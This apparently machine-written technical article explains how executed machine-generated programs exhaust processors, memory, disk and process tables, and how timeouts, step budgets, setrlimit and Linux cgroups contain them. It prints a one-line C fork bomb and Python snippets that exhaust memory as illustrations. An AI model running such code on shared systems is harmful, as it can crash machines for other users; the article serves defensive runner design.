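# Runaway computation when machine-generated programs are executed: infinite loops, fork bombs, memory exhaustion and the effects of timeouts

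## How an executed program can exhaust a machine

Runaway computation is execution that would keep using processor time, memory, disk space or processes until something outside the program stopped it. On a desktop computer, the user can usually stop it by closing the window. It is harder to handle when software writes thousands of programs and other software runs them before anyone has read them. Systems that work this way either search for a program with some desired property or train a language model to write better code. In both, a *candidate* is a program that the search procedure or the model proposes and that the system executes to score it. The *runner* is the program that launches a candidate, enforces its limits, cleans up after it and reports the outcome.

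### Generating, running and scoring

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is a clear example of the search kind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its loop. The system keeps a population of programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones into new candidates. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs and scores each candidate, and the high scorers become the parents of the next round. In most of the paper's experiments, the candidates were themselves search methods, for instance for graphs with many edges and no triangles. Each one ran for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score was the score of the best object it found.

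Reinforcement learning on code uses the same loop, but also updates the model that writes the candidates according to their scores. This model is called the *policy* because it can be regarded as a probability distribution over the programs it may write. The simplest score is a *binary reward*, which is 1 if a program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Training then makes programs like the successful ones more likely. The strength of the adjustment depends on the *advantage*, which is how much better a sample scored than some baseline. Suppose the model writes eight programs for one exercise and three pass. The average reward is 3/8, so with the average as baseline each passing program has an advantage of +5/8 and each failing one −3/8 (many implementations rescale these numbers). The method needs no worked solution to the exercise, but everything it learns about correctness depends on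 what the runner reports after executing the candidates.

*RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides one cycle of such training into three stages. In the rollout stage, the model writes its responses. In the reward stage, a sandbox (a closed-off environment) executes the code, and the third stage updates the model. Each cycle measured in the paper covered 128 exercises with eight responses each, or 1,024 candidates. For code, rollout took 66% of the time, reward 13% and the update 21%.

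### One hang in a batch

Many of these systems are synchronous, meaning the update starts only when the whole batch has its scores. This guarantees that every response comes from the newest version of the model, but the slowest candidate delays the whole update. If 1,023 candidates finish within a second and one never finishes, a runner without limits waits forever, and the expensive processors that should be training the model sit idle.

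Published measurements mostly concern slow members of a batch, since no one lets an endless program keep running. *BatchGen* (2026), a system for running language models on large batches, reports training runs with 256 responses per cycle in which the last eight or fewer took between 30% and 80% of the rollout time. Those responses were long texts rather than hung programs, but both delay the rest of the batch in the same way. *Heddle* (2026) found that execution times were also highly skewed for coding agents, which execute commands while they work. *Code-A1* (2026), a method that trains one model to write code and another to write tests, cut off every execution after ten seconds for this reason.

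A search without a common waiting point degrades less noticeably. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve with 2 to 20 threads that worked more or less independently. If there were no time budget and one candidate in a thousand hung, each hang would remove one thread for good, and all 20 threads would be gone after about 20,000 candidates on average.

One in a thousand sounds rare. But if each candidate hangs with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, a batch of 1,024 is free of hangs with probability 0.999^1024, or about 36%. The other 64% of batches contain at least one. The same formula gives the following values for other rates and for a smaller batch:

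| Share of candidates that hang | Chance of at least one in 256 | Chance of at least one in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Hangs probably cluster rather than occur independently, because eight answers to one exercise come from the same model and tend to share mistakes. Fewer batches would then contain a hang, but those that do would tend to contain several. This hardly matters over a training run of hundreds of batches, because some batch will contain a hang either way.

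### Processor time, memory, disk and processes

The plainest way to use up a processor is a loop whose condition never changes. In this Python fragment the line that should increase `i` is missing:

```python
i, total = 0, 0
while i < 10:
    total += i
```

The value of `i` stays at 0, so the condition stays true and the loop occupies one processor core until someone stops it. Its memory use does not grow and it prints nothing, so from outside it looks like a program doing useful work.

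A program can also be entirely correct and still hold a processor for longer than anyone will wait. The Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, have a well-known short definition:

```python
def fib(n):
    return n if n < 2 else fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

A recursive Fibonacci function can be correct and still take too long to finish, because each call makes two more and the function computes the same values over and over. At ten million calls a second, `fib(30)` takes a quarter of a second to make about 2.7 million calls, and `fib(50)` takes 68 minutes to make about 41 billion. `fib(100)` would take about 3.6 million years to return the right answer.

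A program can exhaust memory by keeping everything it produces, as when an endless loop keeps appending items to a list. A single expression can do the same without a loop. In Python, `2 ** (10 ** 12)` produces an integer of a trillion binary digits, which takes about 125 gigabytes to store. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes a case from training, in which a model learning to solve code-breaking puzzles could run code on a Python server. The model wrote code to put every six-character ASCII string into a list. Even with only the 95 printable characters, that makes about 735 billion strings, or 4.4 terabytes of text before Python's overhead. The server executed the code without any check, and its container crashed. Trying every short password is a standard method, and the model could have done it without exhausting memory by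 generating the strings one at a time instead of storing them all.

Endless output can also exhaust memory, though less obviously. A program that prints the same line forever needs almost no memory, but the runner usually collects its output to compare it with the expected answer. If the runner keeps that output in memory, its own memory use grows, and a memory limit on the candidate program doesn't prevent this. At ten megabytes a second, the runner accumulates 36 gigabytes in an hour.

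Unlike the other resources, disk space stays occupied after the program ends. For example, a candidate program that trains a small statistical model and saves a ten-megabyte copy under a new name at every step will have written a terabyte after 100,000 steps. The next candidate to use that disk may then fail for lack of space, even if its own code is correct. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, avoids this problem by running each trial in a fresh sandbox.

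A program can exhaust a machine by starting too many processes. A process is a running instance of a program, and the operating system keeps a table with an entry for each one. On Unix-like systems, the call `fork` copies the process that calls it, and both copies continue from the same point. If every copy keeps calling `fork`, the number of processes doubles each time, and fifteen doublings produce 2^15 = 32,768 processes. A *fork bomb* is a program whose processes keep starting more processes until the machine can start no more. The administrator may then be unable to start even the command that would stop it, and killing one process achieves little while the others keep copying themselves. A fork bomb can be written by accident. For example, a script that runs every script in its own folder also runs itself, and each new copy does the same.

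*The Missing Half* (2026), a study of safety risks during training, lists slow operations, excessive memory allocation and the steady creation of large files as possible hazards of reinforcement learning on code, but does not count how often they occur. It also notes that several open-source training repositories use no sandbox. In those repositories, a candidate program presumably competes for memory and disk with the training program itself. The next sections describe the old and well-understood limits that operating systems offer against each kind of exhaustion.

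### The halting problem

There is no general way to inspect candidate programs beforehand and reject exactly those that never stop. This result goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, and Christopher Strachey gave a very short proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal* (Strachey, 1965).

Suppose that someone has written a function `halts` that takes any program and always returns the right answer: true if the program would stop, false if it would run forever. Then one can write this program, here in Python instead of Strachey's own notation:

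```python
def p():
    if halts(p):
        while True:
            pass
```

If `halts(p)` is true, `p` enters the endless loop and does not stop. If `halts(p)` is false, `p` skips the loop and stops at once. The answer is wrong in both cases, so no such function can exist. The argument does not depend on the language or the speed of the computer.

The theorem concerns ideal machines with unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has finitely many states and must eventually stop or repeat one. This is of no practical help, because even a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

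The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program. It is still possible to prove whether many particular programs halt, and software that finds such proofs has existed for years. These tools avoid the contradiction because they may answer "unknown". *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with the best of these tools on 2,328 C programs from a verification competition, about a third of which can run forever on some input. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from 2025, ranked second and third, behind the winning tool, when each gave ten answers per program and only unanimous verdicts counted. The models were much weaker at justifying their answers. When GPT-5 correctly classified a program as non-terminating, its formal proof passed an independent validator only 41% of the time.

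Such a checker would probably make a poor filter for a runner. If it erred on 1% of programs that finish and 1% of those that hang, then in a batch of 1,024 candidates with one that hangs, it would most likely catch that one but also reject about ten sound programs. The competition gave the conventional tools up to 15 minutes of processor time, while *Code-A1* allows ten seconds for running the code. The termination checker also needed a time limit, because it might not finish either.

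### Slow or endless

In a lecture, *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin (1999) pointed out that it is easy to find out whether a program stops within a year, by running it for a year. Without a time limit, he said, the problem is that "you don't know when to give up". Watching a program can confirm that it stops, but not that it never will. Without reading the code, nobody could watch long enough to tell `fib(100)` from the loop with the missing line.

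For one small family of programs, there is a known time limit after which any program still running will never halt. These programs are Turing machines, the simplest formal model of a computer, each a short table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) examines the machines with five states and two symbols that start on a blank tape. It reduces them to 181,385,789 cases and settles by computer-checked proof whether each one halts. The longest-running machine that halts does so after 47,176,870 steps, so any machine in this family still running after that many steps will run forever.

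The proof of that number shows how little can be learned from watching a machine run. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them starts repeating only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, which would take about 10^35 years at a billion steps a second. The perfect limit for six states is unknown. The current record holder halts after a number of steps too large to write with ordinary exponents, and nobody knows whether some other six-state machines halt. No general method can compute the perfect limit for every size of machine, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

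A program that has already run for a long time is unlikely ever to stop, and Calude and Stay made this precise in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*. In their example of eight programs, two stop at the first step, four stop later and two never stop. After five steps, six are still running and four of those will finish, so a running program has a two-thirds chance of stopping. That chance falls to three in five after eight steps, one half after 14, one third after 15 and zero after 16. For programs in general, they prove that one can compute a waiting time after which the chance of a later stop is below any chosen level. The theorem relies on an assumption about how running times are distributed, and it applies to random strings of bits. Programs written by a language model are not random in that sense, so the result supports using a time limit but does not determine how many seconds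 it should be.

In practice, the designer of the runner sets a time limit, and a *timeout* is the forced end of a run that exceeds it. (Early program-search systems often used a *step budget* instead, a limit on executed instructions or function calls.) The effect of reaching the time limit depends on the task. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, a candidate may keep improving its answer for the full 100 seconds without penalty. Where a candidate must pass tests, a timeout normally counts as a failed test. Under a binary reward and a ten-second limit, the recursive program for `fib(50)` scores 0, although it would have printed the right number an hour later. The endless loop and a program that immediately prints the wrong number also score 0.

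## Step budgets in early program search, 1958 to the 2010s

Researchers in program search encountered programs that never ended decades before language models existed. In the summer of 1957, at an IBM research centre, Richard Friedberg tested whether a computer could learn a task without being told precisely how to do it. The Harvard Crimson reported on the experiment in January 1958, the same month he published it as "A Learning Machine". Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate an imaginary computer named Herman, together with a "teacher" and a "learner". Herman ran a program of random instructions, the teacher checked the result, and the learner changed the instructions, preferring those that had appeared most often in successful runs.

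Herman failed several hundred thousand times before its first success, at one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. Random instructions can easily jump backwards and loop forever, and a single endless run would have stopped the experiment, so the runs needed a time limit. Since the teacher distinguished only success from failure, a run that hit the limit would have counted as a failure, just like a wrong result. One bad jump would then have counted against every other instruction in the program. Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, compared machines with and without this grading of individual instructions, and found signs that the grading could help.

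### Levin's universal search

In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that needs no cut-off. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program of *l* bits a share of 2^−*l* of the total running time. A one-bit program would get half the time and a ten-bit program 1/1,024 of it. The shares add up to at most 1 if no valid program is the beginning of another. The search stops when a program produces an answer that passes a check, so the method suits problems whose answers are easy to check.

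Suppose that a ten-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps. It receives one step in every 1,024, so it finishes once the search has made 1,024 × 1,000 = 1,024,000 steps in total. In general, the search finds a program of *l* bits that needs *t* steps after about *t* × 2^*l* steps:

| Length of the program | Steps it needs | Total steps until the search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,000 | 1,024,000 |
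| 10 bits | 2,000 | 2,048,000 |
| 11 bits | 1,000 | 2,048,000 |
| 20 bits | 10 | 10,485,760 |

One extra bit of length counts the same as a doubling of the running time. The preference for short, fast programs is therefore part of the published rule, and anyone can calculate how strong it is. An ordinary time limit makes the preference harder to see, because it only separates programs that finish in time from those that don't.

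A program that loops forever uses only its own share of the search time, which is 1/32, or about 3%, for a five-bit program. The other programs keep running, so the search can continue without determining whether that program is slow or endless.

A simple way to carry out the search is in rounds. In round *k*, every program of at most *k* bits restarts and runs for 2^(*k*−*l*) steps, where *l* is its length in bits. The ten-bit program gets 1,024 steps in round 20, which is enough. A round takes at most 2^*k* steps, so all twenty rounds take fewer than 2.1 million, and restarting the programs each round roughly doubles the work.

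The method is still impractical for programs of ordinary size. A 100-bit program is about as long as twelve characters of text, but the search would need about 10^30 steps to reach it, even if the program solved the problem in a single step. At a billion steps a second, that would take roughly 40 trillion years. Practical systems have to concentrate on promising programs, so they also need a rule for abandoning the others.

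Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, combined the same weighting with a fixed cut-off. To test learning software on a wide range of small artificial environments, they used randomly drawn programs as the environments. Drawing the bits one after another gives each program of *l* bits a probability of 2^−*l*, so length affects how often a program is drawn instead of how long it may run. The programs were written in BF, a language with eight symbols, and Legg and Veness added a ninth for random numbers. Each program had 1,000 steps to respond in each cycle of interaction with the software under test, and they discarded any program that exceeded this limit. They wrote that in practice there is little difference between a program that never halts and one that runs too long.

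Legg and Veness reduced the number of discarded programs in two ways. They deleted pointless code before running anything, including the empty loop `[]`, the most common pointless endless loop in BF. They also stopped a program when it tried to write more output than the test required, so some programs that would have printed endlessly terminated normally. About 90% of the programs then stayed within the limit. The discarded programs must have included some environments that would have responded after 1,001 steps or 10,000, so the test covers quick environments better than slow ones. Legg and Veness expected faster hardware to allow a higher limit and more accurate results.

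### Penalties and alarms in genetic programming

Genetic programming uses the same loop as AlphaEvolve, but without a language model. It makes each new generation from the programs with the highest fitness scores by exchanging parts between them (crossover) and making small random changes (mutation). Designers must still score a program that exceeds its limit, and they have done so in different ways.

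In *AI Programmer*, Becker and Gottschlich (2017) evolved programs in a language with the same eight instructions as BF and ran them in their own interpreter. Endless loops were frequent in the early generations, and any one of them could have halted the whole process. The interpreter therefore counts instructions and ends any run that exceeds a user-set maximum. The system can then subtract a penalty from the program's fitness, so that programs with endless loops leave fewer descendants.

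The right penalty depends on what the program did before the limit. In Becker and Gottschlich's example, the task is to print "Hello World", and each of the 11 characters earns 256 points minus the distance between the printed character and the right one, for a maximum of 2,816. If the runner reads the output at the cut-off, a program that prints "Hello" and then loops silently has earned 1,280 points, and its descendants might print the rest. A fitness of zero would discard this partial solution. But without a penalty, a program that prints the whole greeting and then loops forever would earn all 2,816 points, and the search would accept it as finished.

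Becker and Gottschlich's interpreter ran each program until it failed, and the program received credit for its output up to that point. The program evolved to print "hi" has mismatched brackets further on, which did not affect its score. For a task with a longer sentence, they added up to ten points for output of the right length, so that programs that printed surplus characters could no longer reach the maximum score. Scoring partial output works well in this kind of language because programs produce their output one character at a time. If the answer is a single number in an agreed memory cell, the value at the cut-off may be a rough approximation or just whatever the last instruction left there.

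Two years later, Sasanka and Krommydas (2019), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic and Guided Discovery of Algorithms*, used a clock-time limit instead. They evolved Python functions for tasks such as sorting a list or multiplying a matrix by a vector. They ran each candidate with Python's `exec` function and set an operating-system alarm to end the run after, for example, one second. A checker accepted or rejected each function without assigning a fitness score, so a function that timed out could receive neither partial credit nor a special penalty.

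The main harm was therefore lost time. In the experiments, an average evolutionary step took about 7 milliseconds for each set of related problems and tried four variants of a function. In the second lost to a single timeout, a process could have run about 143 steps and tried some 570 variants. The search ran as 112 parallel processes that exchanged solutions at intervals, and a process with many timeouts fell behind the others. To limit this, each process counted its timeouts and ended its current round of search early if there were too many.

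Sasanka and Krommydas also tried to prevent endless programs from arising. They rejected every function that called itself, directly or through other functions. They also blocked a loop that is easy to produce by accident in Python:

```python
for x in items:
    items.append(x)
```

The list grows by one entry for every entry the loop visits, so the loop never reaches the end. Writing `for x in tuple(items)` makes the loop run over a fixed copy, and it stops after the original number of entries. But a program made only of such loops can still take far too long:

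```python
for x in tuple(items):
    for y in tuple(items):
        items.append(y)
```

Each pass of the outer loop doubles the list. A list of 200 entries, the longest input in these experiments, would grow to 200 × 2^200 entries. In principle the program is certain to stop, but in practice it would end only when the alarm went off or memory ran out.

Restrictions on recursion have the same problem. Vistrup (2022), in *Genetic Programming with Local Scoring*, allowed a function to call itself only if at least one argument was smaller than it had been in every unfinished call to that function. Sizes are whole numbers and cannot shrink forever, so every program that follows the rule must stop. The rule also excludes some correct programs, such as a function that looks for the next prime by calling itself on larger and larger numbers. It still permits a function that calls itself twice on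 a list with the first entry removed, which makes more than a billion calls on a list of 30 entries.

Vistrup therefore also limited the number of function calls in one execution. The system scored each expression separately and tended to change those with the lowest scores. When an execution exceeded the limit, every expression evaluated in it lost points. A timeout thus influenced which parts of the program the system changed next, although the system could not identify the expression that caused it.

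In these experiments, correct but extremely slow programs often appeared early. Most of the remaining evolution then went into making them faster, because they could not get a perfect score without finishing the larger test cases within the limit. Much of the exponential running time came from computing values the programs never used. Vistrup suggested a different remedy, lazy evaluation, in which the computer calculates a value only when another calculation uses it. Many of the slow programs would then have been fast without any change to their code, which could have removed much of the pressure for speed.

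### Time limits and program length

A limit on execution also discourages long programs, which matters because evolved programs tend to accumulate useless code. With a budget of 1,000 steps, a loop that must run 100 times can use only ten steps per pass. Two idle instructions inside the loop use up 200 steps, and a few more make the program fail. But a program that needs 300 steps scores the same as one that needs 900, so useless code does not affect the score until the total approaches the limit.

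A step budget also has no effect on instructions that never run. One of Becker and Gottschlich's programs, which prints a different text for each of three inputs, has 650 instructions, not all of them necessary. Keeping programs short usually requires a separate rule about length. Sasanka and Krommydas allowed 12 statements in a new function and two more in one derived from an earlier solution. Becker and Gottschlich mention a preference for programs with fewer instructions, but point out that endless loops can still arise, since a loop needs very little code.

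### Waiting times from theory

None of these limits came from a theory of how long programs run. Calude and Stay's theorem gives a waiting time after which a program is very unlikely ever to stop, but the result depends on how they set up the probabilities. They draw a program uniformly at random from all programs of *N* bits, and they also draw a running time from a distribution fixed in advance. The chance that a program still running at time *T* will stop later is then at most the total probability of all times from *T* onwards. If the distribution of running times is computable, a suitable *T* can be computed too.

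The waiting time therefore depends on the assumed distribution. If the distribution gives probability 1/2 to the first step, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on, the chance of a later stop is below 1 in 1,024 after 12 steps. With the probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and generally 1/(*i*(*i*+1)), reaching the same level of confidence takes 1,025 steps for the same programs. Calude and Stay defend the assumption by noting that any such distribution makes very long times rare, so the choice hardly matters in the limit. It matters a great deal for a cut-off that has to be set today, and they call the choice "paramount" in their closing discussion.

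Calude and Stay have a second argument that does not depend on this distribution. If a program stops after *t* steps, then the program plus an instruction to count its steps describes *t*. A short program can therefore stop only at times that have a short description, and most large numbers have no short description. Calude and Stay calculate that the times at which an *N*-bit program can still stop become vanishingly rare beyond about 2^(2*N*+2*c*+1) steps, where *c* is the extra length needed for the counting, at most 2 bits.

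With *c* = 2, the threshold is about 34 million steps for a ten-bit program, which a computer can run in a moment, and about 5 × 10^61 steps for a 100-bit program. Calude and Stay consider using such thresholds to gather evidence for unproved conjectures, by running a program that searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. They call such computations hopeless for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, whose program has 3,484 bits on one natural machine, and for the Riemann hypothesis, whose program has 7,780.

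Even if a computer could reach the threshold, that would not show whether a program still running then will ever halt. The program could still halt at one of the rare times that have short descriptions, as a program that counts to 10^100 does. Someone who knows only that a program has been running for a long time cannot rule this out.

The threshold also depends on the machine. Calude and Stay describe a contrived computer on which a single bit stands for the entire program that tests a conjecture, which makes the threshold very small. One could also design a computer that wastes an enormous number of steps for each useful one. They conclude that a meaningful calculation needs an "honest" machine, one that neither overstates nor understates the number of steps a computation takes.

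For very small programs, researchers can check every case instead of relying on probability to judge which ones halt. Calude, Dinneen and Shu, in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, examined all programs of up to 84 bits for a simple register machine, a computer whose instructions set, compare and shift numbers in named registers. Each character took seven bits, so the longest programs had 12 characters. They ran each program for up to 100 instructions, then proved that those still running would never halt. Some proofs covered whole families of programs. For example, if instruction 0 jumps to instruction 5 and instruction 5 jumps back to instruction 0, the program loops forever regardless of its other instructions.

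About 3.2 million of the programs halted, including 2.56 million with the full length of 84 bits. From these results, Calude and colleagues calculated the first 64 binary digits of the probability that a program with randomly chosen bits halts on this machine. That probability is about 0.8%, while about 90% of Legg and Veness's random programs finished in time. Part of the difference comes from the languages, because most random strings of bits are not valid programs for the register machine, whereas Legg and Veness chose BF because all its programs are valid.

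In this study, 100 instructions were a perfect cut-off, but only the proofs that followed established this. The shortest program the researchers knew of that halts after more than 100 steps has 57 characters (399 bits) and runs for 102 steps. They also constructed a family of programs with nested counters, where each additional counter adds only four instructions but roughly doubles the running time. Five counters take 156 steps, and thirty take about 5.4 billion. A cut-off that is safe for programs of 12 characters is therefore far too low for programs of a few hundred, and Calude and colleagues call their method "essentially non-scalable".

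### Steps and seconds

The great advantage of a step budget is that the result is repeatable. A program that uses no random numbers or outside information takes the same number of steps regardless of the machine's speed or load, so if it passes within 1,000 steps once, it always will. Under a one-second time limit, a correct program that needs 0.9 seconds on an idle machine may run too long when 111 other processes are using the same memory, and the search then rejects it.

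A step budget is a poor limit on time or memory when some steps use far more of them than others. In BF, every basic instruction handles one byte or moves the position by one cell, so a thousand instructions always take roughly the same time. Becker and Gottschlich point out that this is no longer true when programs can use a disk or a network, since a simple addition may take one clock cycle and a disk access very many. Their interpreter can simulate such operations, which keeps execution fast and protects the devices from overuse. In an ordinary language, even arithmetic operations vary enormously in the time and memory they need. The Python expression `2 ** (10 ** 12)` contains only two operations, but its result can exhaust a machine's memory. A program that waits for an hour executes almost no instructions, so it would not reach its step budget.

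A step budget also requires a way to count steps. This was easy for Becker and Gottschlich, who had their own interpreter. Sasanka and Krommydas used the standard Python interpreter, where an alarm takes a few lines of code but counting every operation would have slowed every program, including the vast majority that finish quickly.

Instruction counting is still in use. WebAssembly is a portable format for low-level code that browsers and servers can run in a sandbox, and some systems that execute it, such as Wasmtime, can limit a program with *fuel*. The runner gives the program a fixed amount, most instructions use one unit, and execution stops with an error when the fuel runs out. The compiler adds the counting code to the program, which slows it somewhat. Wasmtime can instead interrupt the program at intervals set by the runner, which slows it less, but the program may then stop at a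 different point on each run. Fuel counts only WebAssembly instructions, so time the surrounding system spends reading a file or waiting for a network reply uses none. A runner with a fuel limit therefore still needs a limit on elapsed time.

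## Operating-system limits and the clean-up of processes

Wasmtime can count instructions because it compiles and runs the program itself. Most candidates are ordinary Python or C programs, and a runner depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to limit them. The kernel allocates processor time, memory and disk space, and it can stop any process. Unix systems have had limits on single processes since the 1980s, and Linux added limits on groups of processes in 2007.

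### Limits on a single process

A process sets limits on itself with the system call `setrlimit`, which shell users know as `ulimit`. According to Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*, every limit has a soft value, which the kernel enforces, and a hard value. An ordinary process may raise the soft value as far as the hard one. It may also lower the hard value, but it can't raise it again. A runner therefore has to set both values in the new process before any of the candidate's code runs. Processes that the candidate starts inherit these limits.

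`RLIMIT_CPU` limits *CPU time*, the time a processor spends running the program. When a process reaches the soft value, the kernel sends it a signal (a short notification) named SIGXCPU, which ends the process unless the program has code to handle it. A process that handles the signal and continues receives it again every second. At the hard value, the kernel sends SIGKILL, which no program can catch or ignore. With a soft value of 10 seconds and a hard value of 12, an endless loop ends after at most 12 seconds of CPU time. But a program that calls `time.sleep(3600)` uses almost no CPU time and can run for the whole hour, as can a program that waits for keyboard input.

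`RLIMIT_AS` limits the address space, which is the memory a process has reserved, whether or not it uses it. Linux assigns physical memory only when the process first writes to a page, usually a block of 4 kilobytes. This Python program reserves 8 gigabytes and writes a single byte:

```python
import mmap
block = mmap.mmap(-1, 8 * 1024**3)
block[0] = 1
```

It occupies about 4 kilobytes, but the second line fails under an address-space limit of 1 GB. Some language runtimes reserve large ranges in the same way, so a limit that matches the memory a program really needs can prevent it from starting. For this reason, Beyer, Löwe and Wendler (2017) reject address space as a measure of memory in *Reliable benchmarking*, which describes BenchExec, the runner used in a yearly competition for tools that check software for errors. Linux once limited the memory a process actually holds through `RLIMIT_RSS`,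 but this setting has no effect in current versions.

`RLIMIT_FSIZE` limits the size of each file a process writes, but not the number of files. A generated program that keeps saving ten-megabyte copies under new names would stay within a limit of 100 megabytes per file and still fill the disk.

`RLIMIT_NPROC` limits the total number of processes running under a user account, and on Linux it counts threads, the parallel strands of execution within a process. If a runner executes 20 candidates at once under one account with a limit of 64, a fork bomb in one of them uses up the allowance. `fork` then fails in the other 19 with the error EAGAIN, so a correct candidate that needs a helper process would fail. The limit does not apply to root, the administrator account, and programs in containers often run as root.

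### Sixty-four processes with one gigabyte each

A *process tree* is a process together with every process it has directly or indirectly started. A memory limit set with `setrlimit` applies separately to each process in the tree. If the limit is 1 GB and the candidate starts 63 more processes, the 64 processes can use 64 GB in total without any exceeding its limit. On a machine with 32 GB, they would exhaust the memory if each used half its limit.

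A CPU-time limit applies to each process separately, so a limit of ten seconds allows 64 processes 640 seconds in total. The total can go higher if processes are replaced, because every new process starts with its CPU time at zero. A program that uses nine seconds, starts a copy of itself and exits can continue forever under a ten-second limit.

Exceeding a limit does not always end the run. Beyer and colleagues point out that the kernel kills only the process that broke the limit, which may be a helper process. The main process may then crash, shut down cleanly, or keep restarting the helper.

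A runner could instead add up the memory of the whole process tree at regular intervals and stop every process when the total is too high. But a program that fills memory at 5 GB a second can allocate 500 MB between checks a tenth of a second apart. Checking more often reduces this amount but takes processor time away from the candidate program. Adding up each process's memory also counts shared memory several times, so ten processes that share 500 MB of data appear to use 5 GB.

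These weaknesses were common in research software. In June 2017, none of the benchmarking tools that Beyer and colleagues examined met all their requirements. RunLim sampled memory use at intervals and killed only the main process, and the CProver Benchmarking Toolkit relied on `ulimit`.

### Control groups

A Linux control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes whose combined use of resources the kernel can measure and limit. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) documents the current version. A new process begins in the group of the process that started it and stays there even if its parent ends. Leaving the group requires writing to a special file, which the runner can forbid. The group therefore contains the candidate's whole process tree, and the runner does not have to track individual processes.

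A runner creates a group by making a directory, and sets limits by writing to files in it:

```
mkdir /sys/fs/cgroup/runs/candidate-17
cd /sys/fs/cgroup/runs/candidate-17
echo 1G > memory.max
echo 0 > memory.swap.max
echo 1 > memory.oom.group
echo "200000 100000" > cpu.max
echo 64 > pids.max
```

The limit in `memory.max` applies to all processes in the group together, so 64 processes would average 16 megabytes each. The kernel counts memory in use, not memory that is only reserved, and it counts a shared page once. When the group reaches the limit, the kernel first tries to free memory, for example by dropping cached file contents. If that is not enough, it carries out a *memory kill*, the forced end of a process or container that has exceeded its memory limit.

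The next setting, `memory.swap.max`, limits the use of swap space, an area on disk that the kernel uses when memory is short. Without this limit, the candidate could grow well beyond 1 GB as the kernel moved its data to disk, and it would run much more slowly.

A memory kill normally ends one process and leaves the others running. A candidate program with four worker processes may lose one and then wait forever for that worker's result, as can happen with Python's `multiprocessing.Pool`. The run would then end in a timeout, although the cause was memory exhaustion. With `memory.oom.group` set to 1, the kernel kills all processes in the control group.

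A milder setting, `memory.high`, slows the processes and puts them under pressure to give up memory instead of killing them. Heo recommends it when another program watches the group and can grant more memory or end the work. In a runner that does neither, a memory problem could become a timeout.

The two numbers in `cpu.max` are in microseconds. In each period of 100,000 microseconds (100 milliseconds), the group may use 200,000 microseconds of CPU time, equivalent to two processor cores. If it has eight busy threads on eight cores, they use up this allowance in 25 milliseconds, and the kernel pauses them for the remaining 75. An alternative, `cpu.weight`, divides CPU time among groups in proportion to their weights. A group with weight 200 gets twice as much as one with weight 100 when both are busy, and either can use the whole processor when the other is idle, so a candidate's speed depends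 on what the other groups are running.

Neither setting limits total CPU time, so an endless loop can continue forever at the permitted rate. To enforce a total limit, the runner has to read the group's accumulated CPU time from `cpu.stat` and end the run itself. If it checks every tenth of a second, a group with two cores can exceed the limit by about 0.2 CPU seconds.

All these limits set a maximum and reserve nothing. A runner can give 100 groups 1 GB each on a machine with 64 GB, and this works as long as most of them use far less. If they all approach their limits, the machine itself runs out of memory, and the kernel may kill any process on it, including the runner. Groups can be nested, so the runner can place all candidates inside a parent group with a limit of, say, 48 GB, which no setting in the groups below it can override.

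A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware and separates the candidate program from the host more strongly than a container built from control groups does. In the BenchKit system, however, the virtual machine took an average of 40 seconds to start for each run.

### A fork bomb that meets a cap of 64

The file `pids.max` limits the number of processes and threads in the group. Heo explains that this needs its own setting because a fork bomb is likely to use up the available process numbers before it reaches a memory limit. In C, a fork bomb takes one line:

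```c
int main(void) { while (1) fork(); }
```

This example assumes, for simplicity, that all copies of a fork bomb call `fork` at the same moment. With `pids.max` set to 64, the group grows from one process to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and, after six rounds, 64. In the seventh round, all 64 calls fail with EAGAIN, and the kernel adds the failures to a counter in `pids.events`. The program does not handle the error, so the 64 processes keep calling `fork` and use all the CPU time that `cpu.max` allows until the runner kills them. But if the machine's process table has 32,768 entries, 32,704 remain available to everything else, including the command that ends the run.

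In a Python version of the fork bomb, a failed `os.fork()` raises an exception, and any copy that does not catch it exits. This eventually frees a slot for another copy, so the individual processes keep changing while their number stays at or below 64.

The cap can also stop correct programs. Some numerical libraries start one thread for every processor core they detect. On a machine with 96 cores, such a library would fail under a cap of 64, even though `cpu.max` limits the candidate to two cores' worth of time. The designer must set the cap above what legitimate programs need or configure the library to use fewer threads.

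### CPU time and wall-clock time

*Wall-clock time* is the time that passes on a clock. It differs from CPU time whenever a program waits or uses several cores. In one example run from BenchExec, a tool used 2.5 seconds of CPU time in 1.5 seconds of wall-clock time because it ran on more than one core.

Each kind of limit catches programs that the other misses or catches late. The following cases assume limits of 10 seconds of CPU time for the whole process tree and 30 seconds of wall-clock time:

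| Candidate | CPU time | Wall-clock time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless loop on one free core | 10 s | 10 s | CPU limit ends it |
| Endless loops in eight processes on eight free cores | 10 s | 1.25 s | CPU limit ends it |
| `time.sleep(3600)` | almost 0 | 30 s | Wall-clock limit ends it |
| Correct program with 6 s of work, on a core it shares equally with three others | 6 s | 24 s | Finishes |

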